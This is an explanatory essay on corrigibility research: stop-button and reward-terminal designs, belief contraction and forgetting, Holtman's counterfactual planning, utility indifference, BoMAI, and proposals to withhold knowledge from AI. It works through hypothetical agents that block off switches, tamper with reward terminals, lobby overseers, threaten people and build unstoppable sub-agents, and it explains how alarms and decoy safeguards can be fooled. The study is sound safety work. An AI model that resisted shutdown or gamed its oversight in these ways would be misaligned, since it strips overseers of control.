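A delivery robot scores 10 for delivering a parcel. A supervisor can stop it with a switch on the wall and does so half the time, and a stopped robot scores nothing. The robot can also block the switch, which takes 1 off its score. Its expected score is 0.5 × 10 = 5 if it leaves the switch alone and 10 − 1 = 9 if it blocks it. So it blocks the switch, even though its score doesn't reward staying on.

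The designers could increase the penalty for blocking. It would have to rise above 5, and the robot would then have a reason to look for a less heavily penalized way of keeping the supervisor from the switch, such as locking a door. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when people correct it or shut it down, and they want agents that never have an incentive to resist.

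We might get such an agent by taking the switch out of the model it plans with. That can mean three things, which people often confuse. Contraction removes a belief, along with enough of the other beliefs that imply it. Forgetting removes a variable but keeps its consequences for everything else. Counterfactual replacement swaps a fact for a deliberately different one, which the agent treats as true when it plans. In the robot's case, only counterfactual replacement reliably removes the reason to block the switch.

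### Contraction

The standard theory of contraction is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The theory treats an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that contains all its logical consequences (*Logic of Belief Revision*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). Contracting K by a sentence p produces a smaller set, K ÷ p, that no longer implies p.

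Deleting only the fact itself is rarely enough. Suppose a robot, R7, believes that every robot in the building has an off switch and that R7 is a robot in the building. If the designers delete only "R7 has an off switch", the robot can immediately derive it again from those two beliefs. The designers must also delete one of the two, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

AGM handles the choice with remainders, which are the largest subsets of K that do not imply p. One remainder keeps the rule about every robot but drops the belief that R7 is a robot, and another keeps that belief but drops the rule. A selection function picks the remainders most worth keeping, and the contraction keeps only the beliefs they share. If it picks both of these remainders, the robot loses both the rule and the belief about R7. The result depends on a ranking that somebody has to supply, so it is not unique.

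Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by "entrenchment", so that an agent first gives up those with the least explanatory power and keeps a law of nature over a single fact. This is sensible for a scientist, but it has an odd effect on R7, which would keep the rule about every robot in the building and give up its belief that it is one of those robots.

AGM also requires a contraction to remove as little as possible. Under one of its postulates, recovery, adding p back also restores everything that was removed with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later, the reader learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Under recovery, the reader would again believe in both the son and the daughter, though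 the only evidence for them was the novel.

Recovery is undesirable in a safety mechanism because a robot that rediscovered its switch would also get back everything else the designers had removed with it. The postulate need not hold if contraction works on a plain list of sentences whose consequences are worked out afterwards, which is closer to how engineers store a readable model. For full belief sets, finding a plausible contraction without recovery is still an open problem. The best-known candidate, severe withdrawal, links unrelated beliefs. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, giving up at least one of these beliefs would force her to give up the other.

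Even a successful contraction may not change what R7 does. It leaves R7 with no belief about whether anyone will stop it, but R7's model can still represent the possibility, and its planner needs a probability. If the planner sets the probability of being stopped at q, leaving the switch alone is worth 10 × (1 − q) and blocking it is still worth 9, so R7 will block the switch if q is above 0.1.

### Forgetting

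Forgetting takes a variable out of the agent's vocabulary. Eiter and Kern-Isberner, in *A Brief Survey on Forgetting from a Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Perspective*, trace the idea to the logician George Boole in 1854. Lin and Reiter's paper of 1994 made it a topic in AI. To forget p, someone writes out the knowledge base (KB) once with p true and once with p false, and joins the two with "or":

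forget(KB, p) = (KB with p true) or (KB with p false)

In Eiter and Kern-Isberner's example, a host will serve red or white wine, fish calls for white, and beef calls for red. Setting "fish" to true leaves "the host serves white, and beef calls for red". Setting it to false leaves "the host serves red or white, and beef calls for red". Joining the two with "or" simplifies to the second statement, which is the result of forgetting "fish". Forgetting always gives the same result up to rewording, and the order in which several variables are forgotten does not matter.

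Contraction differs from forgetting on the same knowledge base. Contracting "there is fish" changes nothing, because the host never believed that there was fish. Suppose the host has another rule, that a meal without fish also calls for white. The two rules together imply that the wine will be white, and the host still believes this after forgetting about fish. But to contract the rule "fish calls for white", the host must also give up the belief that the wine will be white, because the belief implies the rule.

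Forgetting preserves too much to keep a switch safe. Suppose the robot's model contains two rules: if the supervisor walks to the wall, she presses the switch, and if she presses the switch, the robot stops. The designers have the robot forget the pressing. With "she presses" true, the rules reduce to "the robot stops". With it false, they reduce to "she does not walk to the wall". Joined with "or", these are equivalent to

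if the supervisor walks to the wall, the robot stops

The robot no longer has any concept of pressing the switch, but it still has a reason to keep the supervisor away from the wall.

Forgetting a variable is supposed to leave information about the rest of the world intact. Lin and Reiter's definition guarantees that every consequence that does not mention the forgotten variable survives, and Delgrande (2017) calls this a key assumption of the whole field. *Forgetting and Update*, by Nayak, Chen and Lin, describes forgetting as a reduction in what the agent's language can express.

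Forgetting a single fact can also leave a visible gap. If the robot believes that everything in the building has an off switch and forgets "R7 has an off switch", it is left with "everything in the building other than R7 has an off switch". Lin and Reiter's example starts from the single statement that everyone is a student, and forgetting that John is a student leaves "everyone other than John is a student".

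Forgetting a variable can erase a safety rule. *Dual Forgetting Operators in the Context of Weakest Sufficient and Strongest Necessary* (2023) describes a physical system that must keep either its temperature or its pressure low. The temperature sensor breaks, so the engineers forget the temperature variable. The rule then becomes "true", which any state satisfies, because a low temperature would have met it whatever the pressure. The dual operation takes two versions of the rule, one for low temperature and one for high, and joins them with "and", which leaves "keep the pressure low". Engineers who remove a variable from both an agent's model and its safety rules therefore need a different operation for each.

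For probabilities, as *Propositional Independence* (2011) points out, forgetting a variable is the same as marginalization, or summing it out:

P(x) = Σₛ P(x, s)

The flat journey time of 5.0 minutes for corridor A came from a sum of this kind. In the switch case, the designers can sum over whether the supervisor stops the robot, which leaves

P(delivery | leave the wall alone) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

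P(delivery | put a box against the wall) = 1

The model no longer includes a switch, but it contains the fact that deliveries go better after the robot has put a box against a certain wall. Moving the box carries a penalty of 1, so the robot compares 9 with 5 and moves it.

### Counterfactual replacement

The designers can instead change the planning model so that pressing the switch has no effect. The robot then expects to score 10 if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it blocks the switch, so it leaves the switch alone. In reality, the supervisor still stops the robot half the time, so its average score is 5, not the 10 that the altered model predicts.

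| Model the robot plans with | Leave the switch alone | Block the switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5 | 9 | Block |
| Belief about being stopped contracted | 10 × (1 − q), where q is a guess | 9 | Block if q is above 0.1 |
| Pressing the switch forgotten | 5 | 9 | Block |
| Switch replaced by one that does nothing | 10 | 9 | Leave alone |

The replacement removes one reason for the robot to interfere with the switch, but gives it no reason to protect the switch. Suppose the switch's casing sticks out into the corridor, and moving it would save the robot 0.5 points. The robot expects 10.5 points if it moves the casing and 10 if it doesn't, so it moves the casing and may pull out the wires. A person who knew what the switch was for would be unlikely to take that risk for so small a gain.

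### Holtman's two diagrams

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) turns counterfactual replacement into a general design method. The method is intended for future machines that match or exceed people at general problem solving, but it suits any agent that has a separate planner and world model. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which round nodes stand for things that happen, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node also has a rule for computing its value, like a cell in a spreadsheet, so a complete diagram specifies a simulator. To make a counterfactual world, a designer copies a diagram and changes part of the copy. Holtman's first example is a copy of a dice game in which a red die has a six on every face.

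Describing the agent takes two diagrams. One shows the learning world, which is the world the agent is actually in. There, the state leads to an action, the state and action lead to the next state, and a record o of these states and actions builds up. A learning system uses o to compute L, a prediction of how each action changes the state.

The planning world exists only inside the agent's computer. It starts from the present state s, uses L to project the future, and attaches a reward to each step. The best policy in this diagram, written π*ₚ, is the one that maximizes

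U = expected value of Σₜ γᵗ Rₜ

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount on later rewards. An agent definition then connects the two worlds:

π(o, s) = π*ₚ(s), where p uses the L learned from o

At every step, the agent updates L, builds a new planning world that starts from the present, finds the best policy there, and carries out that policy's next action in the real world. Holtman calls the agent a factual planner if the planning world is the best available forecast, and a counterfactual planner if the designers have deliberately made it inaccurate. In a simple counterfactual planner, the planning world ends after N steps although the agent will run for much longer. That agent never starts a project that yields reward only after N steps, which makes it easier to oversee.

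Designers can also use the method to decide which changes to make. An agent is indifferent to a node if its expected reward stays the same whatever rule the designers write for that node. If the agent's actions can affect the node, designers can check for indifference by following the arrows. If no path leads from a decision through the node to a reward, the agent is indifferent to the node and has no direct reason to influence it.

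In the complete model of the delivery robot, the robot's decision affects whether the switch is pressed, which affects whether the robot stops, which affects the delivery and its reward. Cutting the arrow between the pressing and the stopping means that pressing the switch no longer affects anything else in the model. The decision also affects the casing's position, which affects the length of the journey and therefore the reward, and the cut leaves this second path intact.

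Designers therefore have to find every path to reward that runs through the thing they want the agent to ignore, and delete or reroute its arrows. They also have to avoid cutting too much, because an agent with no reward nodes is indifferent to everything and so is useless.

### The stop button and the reward terminal

Holtman's stop-button agent has an extra node in the learning world for its operating mode, which is either "go" or "stop". The agent carries out its planned action in "go" and does nothing in "stop". The mode changes permanently to "stop" if someone presses the button, if the agent has run longer than a set time, or if U, the total reward it expects in the planning world, rises above a set maximum. The time limit is for cases where the overseers can no longer act. The limit on U guards against a sudden jump in the agent's power, from either intelligence or resources.

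The planning world has a button but no mode node. The simulated people can press the button, but the simulated agent carries on regardless. So the agent can know about the button and keep learning about it, and the design leaves only the button's effect out of the agent's plans.

In Holtman's design, only the simulated agent in the planning world pursues the reward, and for that agent the stop button does nothing. The real agent carries out the simulated agent's choices. Holtman uses this distinction to answer the objection that a clever enough agent would notice that the button reduces its reward and remove it. The answer is right for the agent as specified, but it requires every decision to come from the planning world. A language model that also did its own planning outside that world would not meet this condition.

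The reward-terminal agent deals with a harder problem. People seldom write a correct reward function on the first try, so they want a terminal where they can enter a better one later. For example, owners who want to make people happy might reward the agent for each smiling person, discover that it is handing out drugs, and then exclude smiles caused by drugs. But the agent has an obvious reason to tamper with a terminal that sets its reward.

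Suppose the terminal currently rewards paperclips and the agent has two possible actions. It can make 10 paperclips, or it can make none and enter a new function that pays 10^10000 at every step. If the planning world is accurate, the values over two steps are

make paperclips: 10 + γ × (at most 10)

enter the new function: 0 + γ × 10^10000

The agent enters the new function. If people stood in its way and it had only a 1% chance of beating them, it would still start a fight, because it would gain so much by winning.

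Holtman removes the temptation by rerouting arrows. In the accurate planning world, the terminal's signal at each step determines the reward for that step. In the altered one, the signal at the start determines the reward for every step. The agent can still plan to type in 10^10000, but its simulated rewards will go on counting paperclips:

make paperclips: 10 + γ × (at most 10)

enter the new function: 0 + γ × (at most 10)

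So the agent makes paperclips and never plans for a change to its function. When the owners enter a new function, the agent's next planning world starts with it, and the agent pursues it from then on.

### Editing a readable world state

Neither of these designs needs a fully readable model. The designers draw the main nodes and arrows themselves, and L can be close to a black box. A readable state allows finer edits. Holtman imagines a state that is a long list of physical objects, each with its position and motion, and an editing step that changes the list before planning starts:

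planning state = edit(estimated state)

The designers could add a strong barrier around the agent's computer to the model instead of paying to build a real one. If they worry that the agent might fight people over resources, they could give the simulated people weapons or allies that the real ones lack, so that the agent expects to lose. Or they could delete weapons that the real people have, so that the agent does not prepare for them. Deleting the stop button from the model works the same way.

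A readable state gives the designers another way to detect tampering, since software can search the list for objects that should not be near the computer. But the list is only an estimate from sensor data, and misleading data could cause it to omit an intruding object.

### How these designs can still fail

Cutting the direct path still leaves the agent with indirect reasons to block the stop button. Holtman describes a paperclip-making agent that considers threatening to kill people unless they help it. If the planning world predicts people's behavior well, threats will work better there when the victims cannot reach the button. The agent then has a reason to block the button, even though pressing it does nothing in its plans. In what Holtman calls the lucky case, the limit on U would stop the agent first, because a plan that is very likely to succeed has a high expected reward.

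The agent might also damage the terminal by accident, as the delivery robot might damage its switch. Although the agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, it could use the terminal's metal to make paperclips or spare parts. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a supply of scrap nearby that is easier to get. For the delivery robot, this would mean moving the switch out of the corridor. Errors in L, or the random actions some agents take to learn, could cause similar damage.

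The learned part of the model, L, might also restore what the designers removed. Holtman notes that L could include a model of the agent's own computer, built from observation or design documents on the internet. If L is badly learned, this modeled computer might control the simulated machinery in place of the planned actions. If it included the stop mechanism, pressing the button would affect the plan again. Holtman expects that a learning system will usually avoid this mistake if it favors compact explanations and has seen the results of some random actions.

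Sub-agents are a more serious problem. If the agent builds a second machine to help it, it does so to raise its planned reward, and putting a stop button on the helper would not raise that reward. The limit on U covers the combined power of the agent and its helper, so it may stop the agent before the helper is built. But if their combined power passes the limit only once the helper is running, the agent stops and the helper keeps going. Holtman calls the general problem unsolved.

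Holtman therefore recommends several independent safeguards and says that no design can reduce the risk to zero. One group protects the agent's computer and its paperclip counter. The designers cap the reward per step, so that tampering can earn at most some total B, and surround the equipment with alarm sensors. Setting the penalty for an alarm at 200 × B deters even an agent that is 99% sure of going undetected, because the remaining 1% chance carries an average penalty of 2 × B. The designers can also place a decoy button behind a weaker alarm and attach a reward larger than B to it. Pressing the button shuts the agent down, but the planning world leaves this out, so an agent that learns to fool the sensors should go for the decoy first.

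### Paying the agent to be indifferent

An older approach leaves the world model accurate and changes the reward. In its simplest form, the robot gets a fixed reward h whenever the supervisor stops it. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 5 + h/2, and blocking it is still worth 9, so the robot blocks the switch if h is less than 8. If the robot could also press the switch itself, losing 1 unit of reward to do so, pressing would be worth h − 1, and the robot would do it if h were more than 12. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone when h is between 8 and 12. If blocking or pressing the switch reduced its reward by only 0.1, this safe range would shrink to between 9.8 and 10.2.

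Soares and colleagues proved that both errors are possible in general. They consider too large a reward potentially very dangerous, because an agent that could not reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to make someone else press it. A fixed reward also goes out of date. If parcels became worth 20 and h stayed at 10, the robot would go back to blocking the switch.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, makes the payment adjust itself. In his scenario, a guard sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI that turns against people. Ordinarily, the AI would deal with the guard or the explosives first. If it is indifferent to the explosion, it has no reason to take that extra step, so the explosives should still work. He arranges for a random physical event, such as a quantum measurement, to decide whether the detonator goes off, and makes it almost certain that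 it will. He then changes the score u of each outcome with an explosion to

v = u − (average u with an explosion) + (average u without one)

taking both averages over outcomes with the same history up to the event. In the delivery robot's case, this adds 10 to the score for being stopped. Leaving the switch alone is worth 10 and blocking it 9, exactly as with counterfactual replacement.

One reader of an online post about the idea, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, suggested getting the same result by setting the AI's prior probability of an explosion to zero. Armstrong agreed that this would have the same effect but preferred to change the score, because the AI might work out that people had altered its beliefs and try to change them back. If the explosion happened anyway, the AI would also know that something impossible had occurred. Holtman's two diagrams largely address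 this worry, because the false fact is only in the planning world and the learning system can record a button press as an ordinary event.

The same reader thought that making an AI indifferent to the explosives would change little in practice, because an AI that expected other countermeasures would appear cooperative until it could defeat all of them. Armstrong partly agreed, but said that people might at least gain some time if the AI dealt with the other countermeasures first.

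Soares and colleagues tested a version of utility indifference against five requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should not prevent the pressing or cause it. Any agents it builds should obey the button too, and otherwise it should pursue its normal goal. Their version adds to the shutdown score an amount that depends on the agent's action a:

f(a) = E[normal score | not pressed, a] − E[shutdown score | pressed, a]

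The agent shuts down when someone presses the button. Until then, it behaves exactly as if it were certain that nobody will press it, which leads to two failures.

Suppose an agent scores 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the flip is worth 5 on average. The agent plans as if its shutdown button will never be pressed, and it can build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads, so the agent values the arm at 10 and builds it. An agent like this could take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown for every outcome but the best.

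In the online discussion, a reader raised a similar objection, proposing to buy a lottery ticket and arrange to die if it lost. Armstrong answered that his formula compares only outcomes with the same history up to the random event, so a losing ticket has lost in both outcomes. The reader accepted this. But Armstrong's answer does not help when a person presses the button, because the agent can make the pressing depend on a coin flip or on anything else.

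Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem but left the details to others. Holtman's stop-button design fixes it. In the world the agent plans with, the arm presses the button and nothing happens. The coin still lands tails half the time, so the agent expects 5 with or without the arm and has no reason to build it.

The other failure concerns sub-agents. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. They prove that it would not make even the smallest sacrifice to have the machinery obey the stop button, however much runaway machines would lower its shutdown score. The formula compensates the agent for any loss it would suffer in a shutdown, so the agent gains nothing by preventing that loss. Soares and colleagues note that the version in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*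 (Armstrong, 2015) avoids this problem but still makes agents act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. Counterfactual planning does not solve the sub-agent problem, because the agent plans in a world where stop buttons do nothing, and a stop button on the machinery has no value there.

### The car factory

The only simulations of these ideas discussed here are in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020). They use an agent with a reward terminal and a balancing term, which offsets any loss from a change of reward function, in Armstrong's style. Holtman's later design, with the rerouted arrows, makes exactly the same choices, so the results apply to both.

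The agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. At first, a petrol car scores 2 and an electric car 1. After the agent's sixth action, the people decide they prefer electric cars and use the terminal to change the score for a petrol car to −2. At each step, the agent can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars, or build 9 petrol cars and spend the rest of its resources lobbying the people to delay the change. A setting for the agent's lobbying power determines how long each round of lobbying delays the change.

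An agent without the balancing term lobbied to delay the change in its reward function, and with enough power could delay it forever, while the agent with the term never lobbied, however much power it had. In a three-step run without discounting, an agent whose reward function never changes builds petrol cars throughout and scores 20 + 20 + 20 = 60. If the reward function changes after the first step, the agent scores 20 + 10 + 10 = 40 and the balancing term adds the missing 20, so the agent gains nothing by delaying the change.

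In a second version of the factory, the people could also respond to a fault. If they changed the reward function and the factory kept making petrol cars, they would conclude after three steps that something had broken and disable the petrol machinery by force. The agent with the balancing term now lobbied at some middling levels of power, even though it would have switched to electric cars as soon as the people asked. It lobbied because it calculated the balancing term by imagining a future in which it ignored the terminal and the people attacked the factory.

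This is a general hazard of planning with a false fact, because the simulated people react to that fact. For the same reason, Holtman warns that giving the simulated people better weapons could make a reward-terminal agent more dangerous.

The lobbying disappeared again at high levels of power, which Holtman finds encouraging. That seems too hopeful, because the factory allows only one form of manipulation and its agent has a perfect model of its world. The result is weak evidence of what a powerful agent would do with more options.

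Holtman also proved two properties of the agent. When the terminal works properly, the agent always takes the action that would be best if the present reward function were permanent. The agent is also indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals, provided those signals affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. Holtman admits that this second condition is hard to turn into something engineers could build.

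The first property has a drawback, which Holtman calls "bureaucratic blindness". In another simulation, the agent could interrupt production once to build machinery that raised its output from 10 petrol cars per step to 16. Agents without the balancing term built the machinery only if they could at least make up the lost production before the people changed the reward function. The agent with the balancing term built it even at the last step before the change, and never used it. Its world model correctly predicted the change, but its reward made it plan as though the change would never come. A delivery robot that ignores its off switch would be prone to the same mistake, and might start a two-hour job a minute before the supervisor switches it off for the night.

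## Arguments over which facts an agent should lack

Holtman's designs remove the effect of one device, such as a stop button, from the world model the agent plans with. Other researchers would leave out far more: everything about people, the agent's own existence, the world outside its task, or whole subjects such as politics. They support these proposals with arguments rather than measurements. One proposal includes a theorem, but it depends on an assumption that has little evidence.

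### People

*Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, calls for more work on AI that has no human models. They define a human model as any part of an AI that predicts what people want, approve of or do. They worry mainly that an AI with such a model would be hard to audit.

In one thought experiment, a city wants a very capable AI to design its transit system. Engineers first test the AI on made-up cities, and the designs look sensible. If the AI knows nothing about human judgment, a design that looks good is probably good. If it knows what people approve of, it may have aimed for approval, and a bad design that looks good may be easier to produce than a good one. The engineers can't tell a good design from one that only looks good, because they are using the same judgment the AI has learned to satisfy.

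Suppose, for illustration, that half of the AI's designs are good and that the engineers auditing them approve nine good designs in ten. If the AI has no model of the engineers, they might also approve two bad designs in ten. An approved design would then be good with probability 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. If the AI has learned what impresses the engineers, they might approve nine bad designs in ten. An approved design would then be good with probability 0.5, the same as before the audit.

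Leaving out human models doesn't remove this problem entirely. If the engineers reject bad designs and adjust the AI until one passes, they also select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts once per version of the AI rather than throughout the AI's own search for a design.

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that a faulty AI can do more harm if it knows about people. In their toy example, a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong in the AI's objective. An AI meant to satisfy people would then try to make them miserable, while an AI meant to solve puzzles would only fail to solve them. This worry applies mainly to an AI with a single written objective that nobody can correct later. Manipulation is a more general danger, since an AI that can predict how people will react can also predict which lies they will believe and which loopholes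 they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer.

Evan Hubinger, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), describes a concrete proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train the AI only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internals to make sure it isn't modeling anything else. It would be no use for management, teaching or conversation, but Hubinger points out that it might still cure major diseases, which could be enough.

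Hubinger also warns that an AI that thinks only about permitted subjects could still build a second AI that thinks about people. He suggests either preventing the first AI from running any search or optimization of its own, or ensuring that any such process optimizes only for its immediate output. He hopes both conditions would be easier to enforce if the AI had no models of humans, because an AI that models agents is more likely to become an agent itself.

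Another drawback, unique to STEM AI among the eleven proposals, is that it can't help researchers make later AIs safe, because that work is about people and what they want. It could therefore speed up dangerous technology without speeding up the means of controlling it. STEM AI has also become less practical since 2020. The strongest AI systems in mathematics are now general language models that learned from human writing, so a developer who left that writing out would give up the method that produced them.

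Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that a useful AI can do without information about people, because it has to know something about what they want in order to do anything they like. We can count this information in bits, each of which halves the number of things the AI might do. Picking one suitable behavior out of a million takes about 20 bits, all of which describe human wishes, even if nobody calls them a human model. Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this. A transit system is for people, so the task description already contains facts about them, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it.

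Shah's other objection is that a ban on human models would rule out close supervision of an AI's reasoning, which he considers one of the best safety methods available. On a physics problem, feedback on the AI's results alone need not contain much about people, but feedback that also covers its reasoning conveys a great deal about how people think, and the AI will learn it. Shah guessed, with numbers he admitted to making up, that such feedback might increase the information about people in a physics task tenfold but in a marketing task by only 1%, because marketing tasks already contain so much.

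Garrabrant had raised this point himself when the two debated the subject, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He is pessimistic about supervision because he doubts anyone could tell an AI that reasons honestly about people from one working out how to manipulate them. It should be much easier to tell an AI that thinks about transistors from one that thinks about people, and he now considers this the best reason to leave people out.

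This argument is better than the one about audits, at least for a readable model, because a reviewer can flag every variable that stands for a person without deciding whether the reasoning about that person is honest. But the boundary may not hold for very capable systems. An AI that understands agents in general might work out how to influence whoever is running it without having any concept of a human. Shah also thinks that an AI far more intelligent than people could learn about them quickly once it had a reason to.

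The two still disagree about the odds. Shah thinks that supervising the AI's reasoning is more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as leaving people out. Garrabrant gives his own proposal only a small chance of success, but thinks it is worth researching because he has little faith in the alternatives. Shah does support steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which would provide some of the same benefit. A similar compromise could work for a delivery robot, whose model needs to include people as moving bodies it must not hit but doesn't need any information about what persuades them.

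### The agent itself

An agent that doesn't know it exists has no reason to protect itself. Steven Byrnes builds on this idea in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, an essay he labels preliminary brainstorming. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Byrnes's oracle would learn by predicting missing pieces of internet data, and its world model would have no special entry for itself, its parts or the effects of its outputs.

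If the oracle ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might read news stories about an AI project on that computer and learn everything in them, but it would not conclude that it was that project. In Byrnes's view, no amount of third-person information about the world would give it a first-person perspective.

Such a system has no notion of anyone speaking to it, so an ordinary program has to query it. To look for a cancer cure, for example, the program searches the oracle's world model for the most likely course of events in which somebody cures cancer within ten years. If scientists in that scenario combine two existing therapies, people can try the combination. Byrnes argues that an oracle like this would not deceive anyone or resist being switched off, since both require it to know that its outputs have effects. An answer could still omit something important, such as that the cure also starts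 a plague. He would deal with this by asking follow-up questions, which he expects the oracle to answer imperfectly but without intending to mislead.

The drawback is that a self-unaware system can't act. Byrnes thinks that a self-unaware agent would start modeling itself at once, and a delivery robot has to know which machine in the corridor its own motors move. The design also rules out reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding its actions.

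One commenter on the essay agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but said that nobody knows how to build one. A system that predicts the world will often do better if it knows that it affects the world, so training may produce self-knowledge even if the designers don't want it. Byrnes accepted part of this criticism and withdrew his claims that any fixed computation without further input would be self-unaware and that an ideal predictor obviously would be too.

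The oracle's own success would make the problem worse. Once newspapers report its cure for cancer, its data will include its own answers. If someone then searches its model for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the least improbable scenario may be that the scientists in Mexico consult their oracle. The system would then have to predict what it would say itself, and the easiest way would be to work out its own answer and attribute it to the oracle in Mexico. A system that learned this shortcut would in practice be treating the oracle as itself, even without an entry marked "me". Byrnes suggests searching only for scenarios in which nobody has access to an AI oracle, which keeps the shortcut out of the answer, although the system may still have learned it.

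Designers could try to remove every trace of the oracle from its data. Another commenter had worked for an advertising analytics company that anonymized customer data to the standard required by European law, but later found that it could still narrow down any customer to about three people. Byrnes agrees that cleaning the data this thoroughly would be very hard, and would instead keep records of the system's own actions out of the world model. Without a record such as "I wrote this answer", the world model has nothing to match with the newspaper report. Designers could label each variable as knowledge of the world or of the system's own operations, and perhaps prove that the two never mix. Byrnes notes that a programming fault involving the timing of operations could still let information through.

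This reply is good for a program with two labeled stores of information but much weaker for a neural network, whose variables nobody can label. Developers have since trained language models, one of the kinds of system Byrnes had in mind, to answer as a named AI assistant, which adds the entry he wanted to leave out.

Lacking self-knowledge might not be enough for safety. Byrnes argued that a system that stumbles into harm is much easier to control than one that plans it, and he asked for an example of a catastrophe that the first kind could cause. A commenter imagined a program that only tries to fill its memory with zeros. By trial and error, it finds a security hole, then the network connection, and disrupts the internet without knowing that the internet exists. The commenter admitted that this would take a lot of luck, so Byrnes's argument seems right for most software. But the lack of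 self-knowledge only makes the oracle safer, while Byrnes had hoped it would make the oracle about as safe as possible.

### The world outside the task

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) to run in a sealed room. An operator sits in the room with the computer, reads BoMAI's text on a screen, types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining steps.

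BoMAI chooses its actions only to raise its reward for the current episode. Nothing it writes can affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then that reward is fixed, so seizing power outside would not increase it. Most other reward-driven agents would have a motive to seize power, because an agent that controlled the world could control its own reward.

This design removes the agent's motive to influence the outside world but hardly any of its knowledge. Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer that there is an outside world even if it never observes it. They argue that BoMAI would stay harmless even if it knew everything and could see exactly how to take over. Unlike Holtman's agents, BoMAI doesn't have to plan with a false belief, because outside events really cannot change its current reward.

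But BoMAI has to learn this, and it might learn something else. After the operator enters the reward, the computer stores it in memory. In one possible world model, BoMAI's reward is whatever the operator enters, while in another it is whatever the memory cell contains, even if someone changes the cell after the door opens. The two models predict equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. With the second model, BoMAI would have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the cell.

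Cohen and colleagues try to rule out the second kind of model by penalizing memory use. They give each world model a starting weight proportional to

β^ℓ

where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model needs to simulate an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. A model that tracks outside events during the episode should need extra cells. If β is one half, ten extra cells reduce a model's starting weight to about a thousandth of what it would otherwise be. Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1.

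The proof in the BoMAI paper assumes that every harmful model that is accurate enough needs more memory than the true one. In support, the paper reports that among the better agents on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment, which is thin evidence for a claim about all possible world models. The theorem also holds only "eventually", so it does not cover BoMAI's early operation. For that period, the paper suggests, plausibly but only as an intuition, that BoMAI will learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there.

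They also prove that BoMAI will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some episodes, and that it will need the mentor less and less. But no computer could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the whole world and a vast number of alternatives. Even a practical version could only hold conversations in a locked room, so it could advise on a delivery route but not make the delivery.

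A more worrying limitation is that the operator rewards convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues say that such deception is not dangerous, because people can learn from a bad answer and try again. On the next attempt they could, for example, ask BoMAI for the best argument against its own proposal. Their view seems too relaxed, because a persuasive but faulty design for a medicine could hurt many people before anyone found the fault, even if BoMAI was not trying to hurt them. The paper's answer to blackmail is stronger. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless it gets a high reward, but it can act there only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing.

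LawZero's plan for Scientist AI also leaves the system's knowledge intact. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) divides agency into intelligence, the ability to act, and goals, and the plan restricts only the last two.

### Whole subject areas

All these proposals try to keep certain knowledge or motives out of a system that is learning many other things. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (MDL stands for minimum description length), would instead start from a system that knows almost nothing. He assumes developers already have a very capable AI whose contents nobody can read. They would have it write the smallest program that can still learn any subject, a step he calls distillation. Facts take up space, and a good learner can acquire them later, so the smallest program should contain very few. Developers would then teach each copy one narrow subject,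 using material they have checked, which Drexler calls knowledge metering.

The method is meant to prevent an AI with broad knowledge from making long-range plans of its own. A detailed plan for the outside world contains many specific facts, and distillation should discard them along with everything else that learning doesn't require. Nobody has to find or understand the plan first, which is an advantage over editing a world model, since editing works only if people can read the model.

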